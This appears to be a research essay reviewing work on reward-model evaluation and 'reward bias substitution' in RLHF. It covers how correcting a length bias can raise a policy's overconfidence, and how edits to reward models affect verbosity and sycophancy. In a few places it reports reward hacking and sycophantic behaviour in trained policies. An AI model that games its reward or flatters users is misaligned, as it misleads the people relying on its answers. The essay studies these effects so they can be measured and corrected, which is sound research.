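An experiment with ten reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) suggests how misleading accuracy on static pairs can be as a guide to policy quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, or 0.67 with a moderate KL penalty. If the underlying quantities are roughly normal, the more accurate of two reward models gives the better policy about 78% of the time under best-of-n and 72% under PPO. Testing on more answers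 per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

Those odds are probably too optimistic for most practical decisions. Wen and colleagues varied the label noise, so their reward models ranged from good to poor, whereas a developer usually chooses among several good ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, correlated with worse results after RLHF.

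An experiment by Ivison and colleagues, summarized by Lamparth and colleagues, showed the same pattern. It used four reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, gave the worst average result, and one that scored 73.6 gave the best. However, the averages lie within 1.2 points of each other and come from single runs, so the order could easily be due to chance. The KL penalty was also weaker for the larger reward models, which could also have affected the order.

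*RewardBench 2* shows that reward models with different benchmark scores can produce policies that score almost the same. Six reward models from the policy's own family scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

An improvement that people notice can also barely change accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which Shen and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter reward model extra training that changed its accuracy by at most one point. Human raters found the policy trained with the new version more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%.

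All of these comparisons forecast a policy's quality rather than feature drift. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3-8B policies, one with a length penalty and one without. The two had similar scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, but one wrote answers half as long as the other, so even a perfect forecast of the scores would not have predicted the difference in length.

The matching experiment for features would need many reward models. Researchers would measure how strongly each one prefers length, lists, confidence and so on, train the same policy against each, and correlate preference with drift for each feature. The runs by Singhal and colleagues come close for length alone. In 10 of 15 pairs, training against the reward model with the stronger length correlation produced the longer answers. Research on correcting reward biases could have supplied more of this data, but Lamparth and colleagues surveyed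 30 such works and found none that reported enough about the features it had not targeted.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

Results from static tests sometimes carry over to training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps on competition maths problems. The reward was the probability that the final answer was correct, as estimated by a judge with about 26 billion parameters that never saw the reference answers. They had adjusted the judge's probabilities to fit 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and then kept the judge fixed. They also recorded whether each of the policy's 25,600 training answers was actually correct, but did not use this in the reward.

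The judge's calibration error on those answers was 0.074. Its average probability stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so there is no sign that the policy learned to exploit it. An ordinary judge built on the same underlying model, which takes its probability from the model's prediction of the next word, had a calibration error of 0.141.

The policy's answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on the test problems. A run that used the reference answers as its reward, and so scored exactly, reached a similar 1,049 tokens, while a run with random rewards reached only 863. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% from training on the reference answers. Without the reference-answer run, the growth could have been mistaken for a length bias, since it resembles the drift that Singhal and colleagues saw.

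Calibration error is pooled across prompts, so it can hide errors within a prompt, just as a pooled correlation can. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore checked how the judge ranked the answers in each group of eight. When exactly one answer was correct, the judge gave it the highest reward 59.3% of the time, against 12.5% by chance.

In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, so differences in their scores could not reflect whether the final answer was correct. Standard GRPO would have scaled these differences up to the same size as those in other groups. The researchers used a variant without that scaling, which probably helped keep the policy from learning preferences unrelated to correctness.

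The paper describes a company's own judge and has only one run for each reward. Maths problems are also unusual because a program can check the answers. For open-ended questions, people would have to label some of the policy's answers during training. Labelling a random 400 would estimate the policy's true success rate to within about 5 percentage points. For features such as length or lists, a developer needs no labels, because the training run already produces several scored answers to each prompt. The developer can use these to recompute the within-prompt correlation between feature and reward as the policy changes.

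The judge was no longer well calibrated when the prompts changed. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the same starting model on only the 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while the true accuracy was 0.17. The policy doesn't seem to have exploited this overconfidence, since the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% and the answers did not get longer. The policy reached 74.1% accuracy, against 75.3% for one trained on the reference answers, but one run of each is too few to establish a gap that small. The researchers suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

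## Experiments that correct one reward bias and track the others

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model's preference for long answers is making a policy long-winded. The most direct check is to remove that preference from the reward, train again from the same starting policy on the same prompts, and compare the two trained policies. Because only the reward differs, any difference between the policies comes from the edit or from chance, and repeating the runs with several seeds helps estimate the effect of chance. Comparing different reward models gives weaker evidence, because they also differ in training data, size and score scale. Leng and colleagues ran a test of this kind by training Llama against a corrected reward model, and Llama's stated confidence no longer climbed to nearly 100%.

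Retraining with the corrected reward also lets researchers measure changes in features that the edit didn't target. Until now, drift has meant the gap between the reference policy and the optimized policy. In a correction experiment, it means a feature's average under the policy trained with the corrected reward minus its average under the policy trained with the original reward. A feature that fell in both runs has positive drift if it fell less with the corrected reward.

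### A length penalty and what came with it

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. Their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and colleagues also used when Qwen3's chat answers doubled in length. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every hundred tokens in an answer, set λ to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four seeds for each value. The KL weight τ was 0.02.

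| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form trivia) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | | unchanged |
| Changing answers after pushback | | no significant change |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. The policy also became more confident and less accurate on open trivia questions, and its confidence became less predictive of which answers were right. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where correcting one bias shifts the policy along another, uncorrected feature.

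Without a penalty, the policy stayed at the starting model's level on confidence, AUROC and trivia accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage. This control also weakens the explanation that a large penalty merely drowned out the reward model's signal. Trivia accuracy stayed near the starting level with the signal intact, so losing the signal alone should have left it there. With the large penalty, it fell 15 points below that level.

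Overconfidence increased with the penalty mainly because accuracy fell. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with it. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 additional points, and higher confidence for the other 4.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that this happened because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models give higher scores to unhedged answers, so the optimization pressure moves from length to confidence. It's also possible that the shorter answers alone caused it. A policy that has learned to stop early may skip the recall and checking it used to do before answering, and so get fewer answers right and mention fewer doubts. MMLU accuracy would then hold steady, since picking a letter leaves little to shorten. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help separate the two explanations. If confidence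 rose and accuracy fell as much in that run, the reward model's preference for confident wording would explain little of the original result.

The length penalty may also be too large to count as a correction, which by the paper's definition must reduce the reward's reliance on the targeted feature. A penalty of 8 points per hundred tokens does this only if the reward model was adding more than 4 points per hundred tokens. Otherwise it replaces a preference for long answers with a larger preference for short ones. In the re-test of length calibration, this reward model's scores had a within-prompt correlation of only 0.13 with length on AlpacaEval. If the lengths of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a slope of 4 points per hundred tokens would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 15 points, which would be surprisingly large. Lamparth and colleagues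 say they used a fixed coefficient instead of estimating one. The result is therefore probably better evidence of what a heavy length penalty does, and I would be wrong to read it as showing what is lost by removing a length bias.

The trained policy also stayed far from the theoretical optimum. At λ = 8 and τ = 0.02, the optimal policy would divide an answer's odds by about 55 for each extra token, other things being equal. A run that came close to it would probably have cut answers to a few words, but this one cut them by 17%. The 256-token cap left the unpenalized policy little room to lengthen its answers, so we can't tell from this experiment what the penalty would have prevented or disturbed without the cap. With four seeds per setting, the interval at λ = 8 is wide, and the sizes of the changes are less certain than their directions.

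### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues ask whether a correction changed true reward and whether it changed another unwanted feature. The answers give six possible outcomes.

| True reward | No other unwanted feature moved | Another unwanted feature moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed level | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

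The GRPO experiment falls in the bottom right cell if trivia accuracy is a fair stand-in for true reward. Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for success, because quality improves and the new habit goes unnoticed until it grows. The label "no effect" can mislead, since the targeted feature may have changed a lot without making answers better or worse.

The scheme counts only features that have no value of their own, because a correction that makes answers more accurate and better organized is not substitution. It classes partly useful features, such as length, as useful, so it misses some cases that a developer would care about.

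Overcorrection has two causes with different remedies. The correction may have the right target but be too strong, in which case weakening it helps. Or the feature may carry real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a thorough answer, and then removing its effect on the reward lowers quality. To tell these apart, a developer can apply a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction and see whether true reward recovers at any of these strengths.

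The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the correction. One example is the score that rises by 0.5 points per hundred tokens up to 300 tokens and then falls at the same rate. A correction estimated on answers of 100 to 300 tokens subtracts 0.5 points per hundred tokens at every length, so the corrected score is flat up to 300 tokens and then falls twice as steeply as before. A correction estimated on answers of 300 to 500 tokens adds 0.5 points per hundred tokens, so the corrected score rises twice as steeply as before up to 300 tokens and is flat after that. If a policy writes 200-token answers, their length would stay the same under the first correction and increase under the second.

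Raters differ in the same way. In a study by Findeis and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, a rule preferring neutral answers over informative ones reproduced 58.0% of the relevant human choices in one preference dataset and 40.8% in another. Neutrality corrections estimated separately from the two datasets could therefore have opposite signs.

### Why static scores can't tell the outcomes apart

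A single reward model can produce four of these outcomes with the normally distributed features from the mathematics section. Feature 1 is length, feature 2 is confidence and feature 3 is real quality, each with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The reward model's coefficients on these features are (1, 1, 1). True reward is feature 3 alone. The correction removes length, which changes the coefficients to (0, 1, 1).

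The average of the features under the optimized policy is Σc/τ, where c holds the coefficients. Subtracting the original policy's average from the corrected policy's gives

Σ(0, 1, 1)/τ − Σ(1, 1, 1)/τ = −Σ(1, 0, 0)/τ.

So length falls by 1/τ, confidence changes by −Σ₁₂/τ, and true reward changes by −Σ₁₃/τ. In the reference policy's answers, Σ₁₂ is the covariance of length with confidence and Σ₁₃ is the covariance of length with quality. Neither is a property of the reward model. The table sets τ = 1 and Σ₂₃ = 0.

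| Reference policy | Σ₁₂ | Σ₁₃ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Policy C's longer answers tend to be better, and its shorter ones tend to sound more confident. The length bonus happened to improve quality, so removing it loses that benefit. The GRPO result shows the same pattern.

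Suppose the developer tests the original and corrected reward models on a fixed set of answers from somewhere else. The answers and both reward models are the same for all four policies, so every accuracy, win rate and correlation computed from them is the same in all four rows. Lamparth and colleagues prove in general form that there are four reference policies that lead to these four outcomes while the static answers, the reward model, the correction, the true reward and τ all stay fixed. Even if the developer knew the true reward of every static answer, they couldn't tell the rows apart, because the rows differ in the reference policy.

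Real features do seem to be linked, so correcting one bias could affect another. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that a language-model judge marked as siding with the poster were shorter by 124.5 characters on average, or about 20 words, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. On these prompts, selecting for shorter answers should also select for more agreement. When the researchers asked the models for a yes-or-no verdict instead, they found no reliable link with length. The GRPO experiment didn't find more sycophancy, but it measured a different behaviour, how often the policy dropped an answer after pushback.

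### What the proof assumes and where it doesn't apply

The proof uses four convenient policies to show that this divergence can happen, but it doesn't show how often real policies diverge this way. It assumes that the policy reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, with a fixed τ and a fixed reward model. Its construction uses a weighted sum of the features as the score and cuts off the normal distributions at a large value to keep scores bounded.

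It also requires static answers that don't come from the reference policy. If a developer samples them from the reference policy, they can measure the covariances in the table. They can then forecast both optimized policies before training either, by reweighting the samples once with the original scores and once with the corrected ones. With exact averages over all possible answers, this would determine which row applies.

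With a finite sample it often won't. At the KL weight τ in the GRPO experiment, an answer that scores 0.1 points above another gets about 150 times as much weight, so the forecast for each prompt would depend on its one or two best-scored answers. The exemption is most useful at much larger values of τ, and for finding the initial direction of drift.

Under the companion theorem, the outcome is identifiable if the developer measures the features and the true reward under both optimized policies. This is close to true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by those same quantities. The theorem is still useful as a list of what to measure, but its condition is hard to meet because developers of open-ended chat models rarely have a trustworthy measure of true reward.

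The scale of the scores creates a further problem. If the three features in the example are uncorrelated, the formula gives no change in confidence when length is removed. But the standard deviation of the score falls from √3 to √2, and GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, so the first update pushes on confidence about 22% harder than before. A rank-based test can't detect this, which is why Lamparth and colleagues ask researchers to report the spread of the scores before and after a correction.

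### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edited the reward model instead of subtracting a penalty. They used the same five reward models as the re-test of length calibration, and first measured how biased each one was.

To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, where a correct answer can be long or short. For each problem they collected a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. None of the five reward models did. The oldest chose at random when the answers had normal lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite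 bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The researchers suggest that efforts to remove length bias from the training data had overcorrected.

The uncertainty test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

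To correct the padding bias, the researchers average the reward model's final internal representation over padded answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents padding. They then remove the component along this direction from every answer's representation before the last layer turns it into a score. They find a direction for uncertainty in the same way, using hedged and unhedged answers. Both corrections reduced the targeted bias. After the uncertainty correction, the reward models still favoured the direct answer on questions they had ranked correctly without hedges, and favoured the hedged answer on questions they had got wrong. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* didn't fall significantly.

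Fein and colleagues classify biases involving length, uncertainty and the order of answers as simple enough to remove with one direction. One direction was not enough to remove the bias toward agreeing with the user, or a preference they discovered for the writing styles of particular language models.

On the policy side, the length correction had mixed results in the best-of-64 re-test, which didn't follow confidence or agreement in the selected answers.

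These static measurements can be compared with the GRPO experiment because both used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model preferred unhedged answers in the edited pairs, so we would expect training to raise the model's confidence. Stated confidence did not rise, however, until the researchers added a length penalty. The forecast may have failed in the unpenalized runs because a probability given on request is too different from a hedge at the start of an answer, or because the trivia questions were too different from the training prompts.

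### Correcting several biases at once

Correcting several features together makes sense if correcting one pushes the policy towards another. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects seven: length, needless verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It does this by editing only the last layer of the reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of internal values.

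The method trains a small network to recognize each feature in the reward model's internal values, using natural differences between answers and, for most features, deliberate rewrites. It then finds the direction in which those values vary with the feature and reduces the last layer's weight in that direction. For each feature, Liu and colleagues chose the size of this reduction that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points. For a new set of prompts, the method ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits, without needing human preferences for those prompts.

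On three benchmarks of fixed answer pairs, the edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which has 1,000 pairs in which people preferred an answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted than the other, which was at least 1.3 times as long. Before the edits, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 20.3% of these pairs and picked the longer answer on the rest. After the edits, it agreed on 56.1%.

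Liu and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO, one against the original version of that reward model and one against the edited version. Both runs used the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the policies' answers to 100 held-out prompts.

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1 to 10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
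| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The static test predicted the changes in length well here. The original reward model strongly preferred longer answers, and both policies trained with it wrote longer answers. The edited reward model picked the longer answer about 44% of the time, and both policies trained with it ended within 11 words of their starting answer length. The edits used in training may not exactly match those used in the benchmark, because the method chooses edits separately for each set of prompts.

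Under GRPO, the edit shortened Qwen's answers by 46 words and Llama's by 27. Liu and colleagues also ran best-of-n with the same reward models. At n = 256, the edit shortened the selected answers by 42 words for Llama and 37 for Qwen, and it also shortened Llama's more at n = 16 and n = 64. Best-of-n correctly predicted the direction of the change under GRPO, but not which policy would change more.

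Quality rose for Qwen and stayed level for Llama, and sycophancy fell for both, so neither result looks like harmful substitution. However, the sycophancy figures come from few answers, and the paper gives no error bars for these runs. Qwen's fall from 8 in 100 to 4 could easily be chance, while Llama's fall from 11 to 3 is less likely to be. The judge also marked answers that were more confident than their evidence allowed, but the tables don't include those results. They would be the most useful ones to see, because confidence is the feature that rose under the length penalty.

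Only one of the five reward models went through this test, and it had the largest gain on static pairs in two of the three benchmarks. Testing all five would have shown whether a larger gain on static pairs leads to a larger change in the policy.

### Similar cases under other names

Other researchers have seen a correction move a problem elsewhere, though they didn't call it substitution. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues, who found that some reward hacking (gaining reward without doing what the developer wanted) remained after a length penalty, and Africa and Mani, who found new misbehaviour after training a model to be consistent. Both groups attributed these problems to incomplete coverage or a change in the kind of prompts. An older parallel comes from image recognition, where training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue can make it rely more on another.

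The survey of 30 published corrections suggests how much could be going unseen. Five of them show true reward falling in at least one setting, though two of those results come from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test. Another twelve optimized a policy and reported an improvement, but didn't report enough about other features to distinguish success from contaminated success or, given imperfect measures of quality, from harmful substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure any change in a policy's true reward. No work in the survey measured a policy's confidence. The re-test included some of the survey authors' own work, since one of the two corrections, by Fein and colleagues, shares three authors with the survey.

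None of this means that the 30 corrections failed. Some probably worked, but their published results can't establish it.

### What to report, and what it would cost

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a reward correction should optimize a fixed reference policy against both the original and corrected rewards, using best-of-n or a short PPO or GRPO run. The results should include correctness and, as in any test of whether reward biases predict policy changes, the drift in at least length, confidence and sycophancy for two reference policies from different model families. Researchers should also estimate the correction from differences between responses to the same prompt. Benchmark developers would have to provide some of the infrastructure, since current reward model benchmarks test only static answers.

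The best-of-n version takes little compute. With 500 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and two reference policies, it needs 16,000 answers, or about 3 million tokens at 200 tokens each, and both reward models can score the same answers. Training takes more compute because each correction needs 16 runs (two rewards, two reference policies and four seeds), compared with 12 in the GRPO experiment with the length penalty.

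Detecting changes in rare features also takes many test prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 6% to 11%, a researcher would need roughly 480 prompts for each policy, almost five times as many as Liu and colleagues used. Detecting a smaller rise would take many more.

Best-of-n takes less compute than training, but it can't show how training on one set of prompts changes answers to others, because it leaves the policy's weights alone. In the GRPO experiment, accuracy fell on trivia questions that weren't part of training. Best-of-n on the training prompts would have returned shorter answers without changing trivia accuracy, so the most worrying result in the paper would not have appeared. A researcher who can do only a few training runs should probably use them to test prompts unlike the training ones, and use best-of-n to study the features that appear on the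 training prompts.

Even the full set of runs covers only the features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues say that passing such a test can certify only that no substitution occurred among the measured features. A developer who listed only length, confidence and sycophancy would still have missed the goblins.
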